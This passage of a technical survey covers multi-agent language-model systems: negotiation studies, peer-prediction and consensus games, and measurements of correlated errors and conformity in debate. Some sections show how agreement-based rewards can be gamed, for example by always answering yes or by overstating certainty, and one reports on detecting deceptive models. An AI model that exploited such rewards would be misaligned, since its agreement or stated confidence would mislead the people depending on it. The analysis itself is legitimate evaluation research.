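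Agents with similar agreement rates can also differ widely in how much they gain for their own side. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having them bargain over a price with a simulated partner whose limits and behaviour the experimenters knew exactly. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the feasible deals and kept 52% of the available gains. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and kept 69%, about three quarters of what a calculated best strategy would have kept. GPT-4o-mini kept 19%, half as much as a simple program that moved 30% of the way to its limit with each offer.

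More information about the partner helped surprisingly little. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 an exact calculation of what the partner's past behaviour implied closed only 1% of the gap to the best strategy. All 13 models did slightly worse when the partner's messages contained honest hints about its attitude. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

### Knowing whom to trust

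Agreement is much harder when there are five parties and one secretly wants the talks to fail. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had the same five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row, with up to 15 proposals each. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's. After each project, the agents scored how much they trusted one another, and they carried only these scores over to the next.

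The agents quickly learned whom to distrust. By the fifth project in the main setting, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate for either of the study's two main models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. Between 47% and 64.5% of negotiations still failed, although in each one there was a deal that all four honest agents could have accepted.

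The voting rule explains part of the difficulty. If the saboteur votes no, all four honest agents have to vote yes. If each of the three who didn't make the proposal independently accepts it with probability 0.6, it passes only 22% of the time. Some agents held out for a better deal even when they trusted the proposer. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal couldn't pass, although the four honest votes were enough to pass it.

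Explicit instructions on how to use the trust scores helped Grok a lot. With one tough bargainer and three more flexible agents, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% without scores to 68.5% with scores and instructions. The same instructions with random scores had no significant effect, so the agents needed both the instructions and real scores. In another test, agents received scores that earlier agents had formed without instructions, and adding instructions raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points. Gemini gained much less, even though its scores were generally more accurate.

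A high agreement rate can also be a bad sign. In the version without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning switched off had an agreement rate of 99.5%, but also a 67.8% rate of invalid agreements, in which an agent accepted less than its own fallback. In Nash's theory, an agent should reject such a deal.

### Training a model through negotiation

Most of this work tests models as they are. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained one to settle conflicts between values. They used 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as keeping costs low and keeping quality high. The model, Qwen3-14B, negotiates with a frozen copy of itself:

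1. Each copy gets the same dilemma and one of two opposing roles. They talk for up to seven turns.
2. After each turn, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether they have agreed on one concrete plan.
3. If they have, the copy in training writes up the solution. The judge gives it a score from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they haven't agreed after seven turns, the reward is 0.
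4. The program repeats this eight times for each dilemma and compares the rewards with GRPO, the method that also turns majority votes into training signals.

Suppose seven of the eight dialogues earn a reward of 4 and one ends without agreement and earns 0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation about 1.32, so each successful dialogue gets a training signal of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The update changes only the probability of what the model said during the negotiation, not the write-up, so it trains the model to negotiate better, and the model can't raise its reward just by learning to write a nicer summary. But every turn in a dialogue gets the same signal, including a poor offer in a negotiation that ended well.

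During training, the agreement rate on the test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The model mostly learned to avoid bad negotiations, since the lowest score in each group of dialogues rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest was near 5 by the middle of training.

A different judge, GPT-5.2, compared how well the written solutions resolved the conflict. With random sampling, it chose the trained model's solution over the original's in 63% of clear verdicts. When the program always picked the most likely token, this fell to 57%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points over three runs, so that gain is uncertain. A model trained on the same standard without negotiation lost to the original about 60% of the time, so learning to express the right values had made it worse at settling conflicts between them.

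The gains did not carry over well to open-ended questions that involve no negotiation. The negotiating model won about 40% of comparisons with the model trained alone when answers were judged on collective agency. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. The GPQA Diamond score was 26.6% instead of 28.6%, and mathematics scores rose slightly.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't test the parts of the method separately, so the improvement may come from the dilemmas or the opposing roles rather than from the negotiation. They also point out that faster agreement may just be premature compromise. In one of their examples, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime that somebody else is in prison for. One role is to defend confidentiality and the other is to seek justice for the prisoner. The trained model suggests guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, which satisfies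 both roles only if the client agrees.

The reward would not show the difference, because it doesn't measure what either role gains. A dialogue in which one side gives up everything can earn a 5 if the final text scores well. Singh and colleagues do measure the gains. Their system generates a pair of payoffs, one for each party. In its last steps, it adjusts them to increase the product of the two gains and to avoid leaving either party below its fallback. In tests, no proposal fell below a fallback. The system reached 99% of the best possible product on artificial problems, but only 54% and 89% on two collections of human negotiations. It also needs numerical values and fallbacks as input, and a dilemma like the therapist's doesn't provide them.

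## Rewarding agreement through games when the truth is unknown

When agents disagree about a fact and nobody has an answer key, a designer can reward them for agreeing instead of for being right, in the hope that separate agents will find it easiest to agree on the truth. The reward is a score that a program tries to raise by changing how the agents answer. Unlike bargaining, these games are for questions with a right answer.

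To predict how agents will respond to such payments, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each agent such that none can earn more by changing only its own.

### Payment for matching answers

Suppose two agents answer yes-no questions, and each earns 1 point when their answers match. The correct answer is yes for half the questions, and each agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If both report honestly, they match when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so each earns an average of 0.68 points per question. If both always say yes without reading the question, each earns 1 point per question.

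Answering honestly and always saying yes are both equilibria. An agent with an honest peer would match only half the time if it switched to always saying yes, and an agent whose peer always says yes would lose reward whenever it said no. But the useless equilibrium, where both always say yes, gives a higher reward, so training on this reward can push the agents towards always giving the same answer.

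Honesty may not be an equilibrium if most questions have the same answer. Suppose the right answer is yes 90% of the time, and each agent works out the right answer 80% of the time. An agent that works out "no" is more likely to have made a mistake on a yes question (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) than to have got a no question right (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). An honest peer will then say yes with probability 0.62, so the agent can expect more reward if it says yes too.

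### Subtracting chance matches

Peer prediction methods score agents by how their reports relate to other agents' reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) traces them to 2005 work by Miller and colleagues. A simple version adds 1 point if an agent's answer matches its peer's answer to the same question, and subtracts 1 point if it matches the peer's answer to a different question. If both agents always say yes, they match in both comparisons and score 0. If honest agents match 68% of the time on the same question and 50% across questions, they score 0.18 on average.

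| Two agents | Pay for matching | Pay after subtracting matches across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right 80% of the time, independent errors | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both right 80% of the time, identical errors | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One always right, the other right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The subtraction removes agreement that has nothing to do with the question, but not agreement that comes from shared errors. Agents that make identical mistakes score 0.50, almost three times as much as agents whose mistakes are independent. If one of them corrects all its mistakes, its reward drops to 0.30. Two agents that say yes to every question longer than 20 words would also score 0.50 if half the questions are that long.

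The repair therefore assumes that the agents' errors are independent for any given right answer, which is doubtful for copies of one model. It also assumes that the questions are similar and that each agent uses the same strategy on all of them. Even if these assumptions hold, two agents that both report the opposite of what they believe earn 0.18.

### The Consensus Game

Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, used payment for agreement to settle contradictions within one language model. A model may give one answer when asked a question directly, but reject the same answer when asked whether it is correct. The game treats these two ways of asking as two players, a generator and a discriminator:

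1. A program draws the word "correct" or "incorrect" with equal probability and shows it only to the generator.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list.
3. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which word the program drew. If it guesses right, both players earn 1.

This is a signalling game, because the generator can pass on the word "correct" or "incorrect" only through its choice of answer. The players can earn the full payoff with any code they share, whether or not it matches the facts. In Jacob and colleagues' example, the question is where Barack Obama was born. If the generator picks Nairobi for "correct" and Honolulu for "incorrect", and the discriminator reads the answers the same way, they always earn 1 and neither can gain by changing its strategy.

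To steer the players away from such codes, the payoff includes a penalty for departing from their starting beliefs, which come from the model itself. After round *t*, the generator gives each answer *y* a value *Q*(*y*). This is half the average probability, over all rounds so far, that the discriminator assigned to the word the generator is trying to signal. The generator's new probability of picking *y* is proportional to

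exp{[*Q*(*y*) + λ ln *p*₁(*y*)] / [1/(η*t*) + λ]},

where *p*₁(*y*) is its starting probability, λ is the weight of the penalty and η is the learning rate. The discriminator updates in the same way, using the generator's probabilities.

Jacob and colleagues set λ and η to 0.1 and ran 5,000 rounds. By then 1/(η*t*) is 0.002, so the new probability is roughly proportional to *p*₁(*y*) × exp(10*Q*(*y*)). Since *Q* is at most 1/2, one answer's probability relative to another's can grow by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. That is enough for an answer that starts at 0.4 to become the most probable, but not for one that starts at one in a million.

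Suppose the generator starts with probabilities of 0.6 for Nairobi and 0.4 for Honolulu when it signals "correct", and the reverse when it signals "incorrect". The discriminator starts by giving Honolulu a 0.8 chance of being correct and Nairobi 0.2. After the updates, both players favour Honolulu with a probability of about 99% or more, because the discriminator's initial belief was stronger. If the discriminator instead starts at 0.8 for Nairobi, both players end up more than 99% in favour of Nairobi. The game therefore rewards agreement, and whether the players agree on the true answer depends only on their starting beliefs. If both start out favouring the same wrong answer, the game makes them more certain of it.

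The method improved accuracy on several benchmarks in 2023, but the game contributed only part of the gain. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model LLaMA-7B scored 47.3% when a program picked its most probable answer. The generator's starting probabilities raised the score to 56.5%, because they correct for how readily the model offers the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. Its final probabilities, after the game, raised the score to 58.7%. On RACE-High, a reading test for high-school students, the corresponding scores were 46.4%, 53.1% and 56.3%.

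On GSM8K, the same model scored 15.1% with the final discriminator and 14.7% with a plain majority vote. On 200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless answers, the discriminator score of the larger LLaMA-13B fell from 69.2% to 61.1% after the game, although different penalty weights raised it to 70.6%.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that later work extended the game to other ways of generating text, to training across parties with competing interests and to navigation from images. They also reran the original method on newer models with about 7 billion parameters. It scored 77.5% on ARC-Challenge and 59.7% on MMLU, while picking the most probable answer scored 77.0% and 60.0%. The earlier gains may have depended on the weaknesses of the original models.

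### Peer elicitation games

Chen and colleagues replaced the single discriminator with three, each a different language model. A generator writes an answer, and each discriminator reports whether it is correct. The discriminators are paid by a form of peer prediction:

1. A program splits the questions into two batches.
2. For each batch and each pair of discriminators, it counts how often both accept the answer (*a*), both reject it (*d*), or only one or only the other accepts it (*b* and *c*).
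3. It computes the determinant *ad* − *bc* for each batch and multiplies the two results. A discriminator's payment is the sum of these products over its peers.

The experiments used eight questions at a time, in two batches of four. Suppose two discriminators both accept two answers and both reject two in each batch. Each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and the payment is 4 × 4 = 16. If they both accept two answers, both reject one and disagree on one in each batch, each determinant is 2 and the payment is 4. If they both accept every answer, the payment is 0.

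Chen and colleagues prove that a discriminator gets the highest expected reward by reporting honestly, whatever the other discriminators do. Like the simple subtraction, the proof assumes independent errors, which they justify by noting that the discriminators run separately. But models that run separately can still make the same mistakes, and the generator and two of the three discriminators are Qwen models. If two discriminators are each right 80% of the time on balanced questions, their reward is nearly eight times as high when their errors are identical as when they are independent.

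Honesty also isn't the only strategy that gets the highest reward. If one discriminator reverses all its reports, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. The proof that the agents converge on honest reports avoids this problem by assuming that they start close to honesty. Constant reports get no reward, so the equilibrium favours truth more than the Consensus Game's does, but only if the errors are independent and the agents start out mostly honest. The generator gets a reward of 1 when the majority verdict matches the label it was told to aim for.

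After the game, a majority vote scored 70.7% on MMLU and 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 60.0% and 78.0% for the best alternative method. The alternatives also used a vote in which two of the three models were weak. The strongest discriminator alone scored 62.7% and 82.9% before the game, so the vote improved on it by about eight and four points. On GPQA, the score rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

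### Payment for helping to predict a peer

The design by Qiu and colleagues doesn't require answers to match. One agent's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a separate model called the expert estimates the probability of the target before and after it reads the source. The source agent earns

ln P(target | source) − ln P(target).

The source agent earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the expert's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and loses 0.45 if the estimate falls to 0.32. In the yes-no example, honest agents earn about 0.07 on average, while agents that always say yes earn 0 because a constant answer gives the expert no information.

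An agent can earn money under this rule even if nobody else gives its answer. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistake other people will make. Paying agents for matching answers would penalize the same agent for being the only one who was right.

Qiu and colleagues show that if all agents and experts have the same prior beliefs about how answers are distributed, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when the pool is large and varied, but the proof can require a very large pool. Suppose there are four possible answers and both of the theorem's measures of variation in beliefs equal 1. To ensure with 95% probability that no agent can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts.

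An agent is honest here if it reports the answer it reached. In the yes-no example, two honest agents with identical errors would earn ln 2 = 0.69, ten times as much as agents with independent errors. The reward can therefore discourage lying without correcting a mistake that all the agents believe.

In the main experiments, Qiu and colleagues also took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters.

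In tests of how well scores identify deceptive models, an ordinary judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, including when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. This is promising for groups in which some agents deceive, but it provides little evidence about groups whose agents are all sincerely wrong in the same way.

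### GAM-Agent

Some systems describe their agents' cooperation as a game but pay them mainly for confidence and agreement. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GAM-Agent*, apply this approach to questions about images and videos. Three agents interpret the input, for example by identifying objects or reading text, and three critics check facts, logic and completeness. If the agents are uncertain or disagree, they debate for up to three rounds. The payoff of agent *i* is

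*wᵢ*(1 − *uᵢ*) + λ Σ *wⱼsᵢⱼ* − γ*U*,

where *w* is an agent's weight, *u* its uncertainty, *sᵢⱼ* the similarity between its answer and agent *j*'s, and *U* the group's weighted average uncertainty. The sum runs over the other agents, and λ and γ set the importance of agreement and of the group's uncertainty.

This formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Suppose three agents have equal weights, uncertainties of 0.1 and the same wrong answer, and λ and γ are both 1. Each agent's payoff is 0.30 + 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.87. If one of them switches to the right answer with the same uncertainty, and that answer has no similarity to the others', its payoff drops to 0.20.

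Zhang and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists only under simplifying assumptions, such as that each agent chooses only how much uncertainty to report. With fixed weights, an agent always gets a higher payoff by reporting less uncertainty, so in equilibrium every agent claims to be certain. The working system gives each agent a weight proportional to e^(−β*u*), where *u* is the agent's uncertainty and β controls how strongly it counts, rather than using the full payoff to set the weights. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, the system estimates uncertainty from hedging language, so an agent can gain influence just by writing more assertively.

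On MMBench, a test of visual reasoning, GAM-Agent raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 82.6% to 89.0%. The best of five other multi-agent methods scored 87.7%. But GAM-Agent scored only 86.5% in a separate experiment with the same model, benchmark and three-round limit, so its lead is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out plain voting, which Choi and colleagues found hard to beat.

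### Coordination without debate

In *From Debate to Equilibrium*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to coordinate agents without the overhead of having them read each other's answers. In their system, ECON, a coordinator model sends a short strategy to three other models, which answer separately, and then combines their answers. A small trained network sets the temperature and repetition penalty for each of the three models. The aim is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is the best one given its beliefs about what the others know and do.

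The payoff is a weighted sum of three scores: the similarity of the agent's answer to the coordinator's final answer, performance on the task, and contribution to the group's solution. The similarity score rewards agreement alone, so if the coordinator is wrong, agents score higher by giving the same wrong answer. The task score can favour truth only if the scoring function recognizes right answers, and a designer without an answer key lacks such a function. Xie and colleagues also prove that the gap between the agents' rewards and the equilibrium rewards grows more slowly than the number of training steps. This guarantee applies to accuracy only if the reward tracks accuracy.

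With Llama 3.1-70B on MATH, ECON scored 81.5%, compared with 71.6% for three rounds of debate and 67.4% for a vote among 64 samples. It used about 1,630 tokens per problem, while debate used 2,155 and the vote 11,917. Training only on similarity to the coordinator gave 74.3%, compared with 62.7% for a random baseline. That gain is more than half of ECON's improvement over the same baseline, which suggests that the coordinator was usually a good guide on these problems.

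Xie and colleagues conclude that groups of different models do worse than groups of identical ones because they reach an equilibrium less easily. Their results for small models don't consistently support this. Three copies of Llama 3.1-8B scored higher than a mixed group on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K (48.7% to 45.2%), but lower on MATH (67.7% to 74.2%).

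## Testing whether an agreement is independent evidence

Five agents that give the same answer may provide five pieces of evidence or only one. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that their errors are independent, which a designer can check on a set of questions with trusted answers.

### The effective number of voters

The error correlation of two agents is the correlation between their scores when each wrong answer scores 1 and each right answer scores 0. If each agent is wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9%. If both are instead wrong on 19.5%, the correlation is (0.195 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.5.

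Now let *n* agents each be right with probability *p*, with an average error correlation of ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right votes as *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. For *m* independent voters, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of voters:

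*n*_eff = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67 independent voters. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation a group of any size is equivalent to at most two independent voters.

| Error correlation | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
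| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The effective number measures how much the votes vary, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time. If they answer independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the majority's accuracy depends on the source of that correlation. It is 77% if the agents all copy one answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, but it can be 72% if the correlation comes from questions of widely varying difficulty. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses only accuracy and the effective number, so it gives 71% in both cases.

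Agents can run separately and still have correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, it found almost no correlation between two answers from the same model (between −0.01 and 0.03). Across questions, however, their errors correlated at 0.906, because the model overestimated or underestimated the same quantities every time. At that correlation, 30 such answers are worth 1.1 independent ones.

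The calculation has to use errors, not just answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) compared the variation in the number of "yes" votes with the variation expected from independent votes, and concluded that five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. That method needs no labels, but it counts agreement on right answers as dependence, so five models that were always right would count as one.

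### Unanimous wrong answers

The wrong-unanimity rate is the share of questions on which all agents give the same wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) calculates it from the agents' accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and the probability that a wrong agent gives the one wrong answer that the others are also prone to give.

Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 2.7% of questions. In Liu's model, a correlation of 0.5 raises this to 15%. If each wrong agent picks the same tempting wrong answer with probability 0.6, all three pick it in 0.6³ = 21.6% of the cases where all are wrong. They therefore agree on that wrong answer on 0.6% of questions with independent errors and 3.2% with correlated ones.

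Measured rates can be much higher. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question in several medical benchmarks. On three benchmarks, all eight answers agreed for 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13.4% to 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, all eight agreed for 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

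The same work then repeated the questions that had received unanimous answers, adding retrieved documents with evidence against those answers. On the three easier benchmarks, the documents overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without documents, overturned none of 746 answers.

A changed answer is a reason to check further, but not to adopt the new answer automatically. Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and counter-evidence overturns 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. That makes 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones overturned.

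### What debate does to independence

Debate can produce agreement that adds no evidence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this with 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, values, and safety. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. Three copies of the same model answered alone and then debated for three rounds, using the protocol that Choi and colleagues had tested. The experiment covered Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

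In the control condition, called reflection, the agents went through the same number of rounds but saw only their own previous answers. Any difference between debate and reflection therefore comes from reading the other agents' answers, not from having more time to think.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate minus first vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity: debate minus reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
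| Effective voters after three rounds of reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective voters after three rounds of debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Llama's half-point difference could be chance. Debate clearly beat reflection only with Llama, whose accuracy fell when its agents reflected alone. With Qwen, the group was wrong on 10.8% of questions after debate and unanimously wrong on 9.8%. In about nine in ten of its mistakes, then, no agent gave a different answer that could have served as a warning.

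The agents continued for twelve rounds on a subset of 600 questions. On questions where they had disagreed at the start, three debating agents were by then worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting agents. Between 94% and 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. The reflection figures look high partly because they exclude questions on which the agents agreed from the start. Over all labelled questions, even the reflecting agents were worth only 1.27 to 1.62 voters after three rounds, so debate had little independence to remove.

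Most of the agreement came from the initial majority winning over the remaining agent. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. With Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. When the initial majority was wrong, debate ended with all the agents agreeing on its answer 76% of the time with both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

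Batra and colleagues also tested when agents change their minds. They stopped an agent after it read the others' responses but before it wrote any reasoning, and made it choose an answer. When an answer changed during debate, this forced choice already matched the final answer in 65.4% of cases with Qwen, 52.4% with Llama and 48.5% with Gemma. When an answer changed during reflection, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%, respectively.

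In many cases, then, an agent chose its new answer before writing the reasoning for it, so a designer can't count that reasoning as a separate check. But the agents did respond to arguments. With Qwen, the reasoning in other agents' messages accounted for 69% of the messages' influence, and the bare answers accounted for the rest.

The effects may differ in size for stronger models or for mathematics. The study tested three small open models on one English-language benchmark, using one protocol in which every agent reads all the others. Its accuracy and wrong-unanimity comparisons leave out questions with numerical answers, where agents may be best able to find each other's mistakes. Some reference answers are also expected behaviours, such as refusing a request, rather than facts.

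### Whether different models restore independence

Using different models helps, but often less than the number of models suggests. In the estimation task above, errors correlated at 0.591 between different models, compared with 0.906 within one model. At those correlations, 30 answers from different models are equivalent to 1.65 independent voters, compared with 1.1 for 30 answers from one model.

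In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, using results from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

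*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Without the correction, two accurate models would look similar just because both are often right. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80%, the measure is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42, where 0 means the agreement expected from independent models and 1 means complete agreement.

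Two studies from 2026 include newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence entailed or contradicted another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better.

| Group | Average error correlation | Effective voters | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
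| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading commercial models and the five open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between a leading commercial model and a small open one, so mixing the two kinds gave the most independent group. But the three strongest models had the most accurate vote, although they counted as only 1.41 independent voters. Choosing a group only by its effective number of voters could therefore make the vote less accurate. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

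Different brand names are a poor guide to whether models are independent. In Kohli's test, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no statistically clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was meant to complement.

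The best evidence for mixing models comes from problems with many possible wrong answers. Liu generated 12 candidate solutions per problem with one model, then chose an answer either by majority vote among the 12 or by taking the one a panel of different models favoured. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the majority vote was right on 36.7% of problems and the panel on 56.7%, a gain of six problems out of 30. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose only from 43.8% to 46.2%. The panel unanimously favoured a wrong answer on 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions but on none of the AIME problems.

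Even a large group can choose a wrong option if it is plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These measurements also depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, all the agents that answer it correctly appear to share an error. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the average correlation between models from different companies fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after a provisional rescoring, though the first figure comes from only 41 questions. Bad labels probably don't explain Kohli's result, because the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent voters even on questions where at least 80% of human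 annotators agreed.

### How small leanings become a collective bias

Agents that share a slight leaning can become almost unanimous if they also conform to each other. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation from the physics of magnets. For a choice between A and B, let *m* be the share of agents that choose A minus the share that choose B. Leaving out random variation, its value in the next round is

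*m*′ = tanh[(λ*zm* + *h*)/*T*],

where λ is the agents' conformity, *z* the number of other agents each one reads, *h* their own leaning towards A, and *T* the sampling temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose *T* is 1 and *h* is 0.05, so an agent on its own chooses A 52.5% of the time. The group settles at 55% for A if λ*z* is 0.5, and at 94% if λ*z* is 1.5. The threshold is λ*z*/*T* = 1. A chance majority shrinks from round to round below the threshold and grows until nearly everyone agrees above it. With a conformity of 0.2, agents that read four others are below the threshold (λ*z*/*T* = 0.8), while agents that read nine others are above it (1.8). In groups of three to ten agents, the change at the threshold is gradual because chance plays a larger part.

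Okawa tested this on choices with no right answer, such as picking one of two letters or assigning tasks to Jane or John. At low temperatures, even weak preferences grew into near-unanimous agreement within a few rounds. In a more realistic test, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments. At temperatures below 0.5, they quickly agreed on portfolios that held too many American stocks and had lower returns.

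Mixing agents weakened the effect. Groups of three identical models ended with *m* between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the leaning Okawa gave them. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Different models conform to different degrees and lean in different directions, so a mixed group responds less sharply. Giving copies of one model different temperatures also reduced bias and improved results in both realistic tasks.

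On questions with a right answer, *h* can also include a leaning towards the truth, which conformity amplifies in the same way. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that debate strengthened both right and wrong majorities. Raising the temperature weakens the effects of both the leaning and conformity, and at very high temperatures the agents choose at random. In Okawa's controlled tests, agents saw only each other's choices, so the equation doesn't capture the effect of a good argument.

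### A test procedure

A designer can test a group before relying on its agreement:

1. Collect labelled questions of the kind the system will face. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled at about 200. Check the answer key wherever all agents contradict it.
2. Have the agents answer separately. Calculate the accuracy of each agent and of the vote, the error correlation of each pair, and the effective number of voters.
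3. If the agents will debate, run them twice on the same questions for the same number of rounds, once with the other agents' responses and once without.
4. For both runs, calculate the accuracy, the wrong-unanimity rate and the effective number again.

Each question should count as one observation, however many agents vote on it. When Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses on samples of 100 questions, they found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each question once.

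Two hundred questions are also too few to detect small differences. If 12 of 120 unanimous answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between 6% and 17%. A three-percentage-point rise in wrong unanimity, as with Qwen, is six questions out of 200, so detecting it reliably may take 1,000 questions or more.

| Reading | What to do |
|---|---|
| Debate is no more accurate than the first vote | Skip the debate and use the first vote. |
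| Debate is more accurate, but wrong unanimity is higher than in the control | Use the debated answer, but judge confidence by the first answers and flag questions on which they differed. |
| Many unanimous first answers are wrong | Check unanimous answers too, with a tool, retrieved documents or a person. |
| The effective number is close to 1 | Count the group as one agent. Replace copies with models that make different mistakes on the sample. |
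| The vote is less accurate than the best agent | Use that agent or a weighted vote, and confirm the choice on new labelled questions. |
| The effective number is well above 1, the vote beats the best agent and few unanimous answers are wrong | Treat agreement as evidence for this kind of question, and repeat the test when the models or questions change. |

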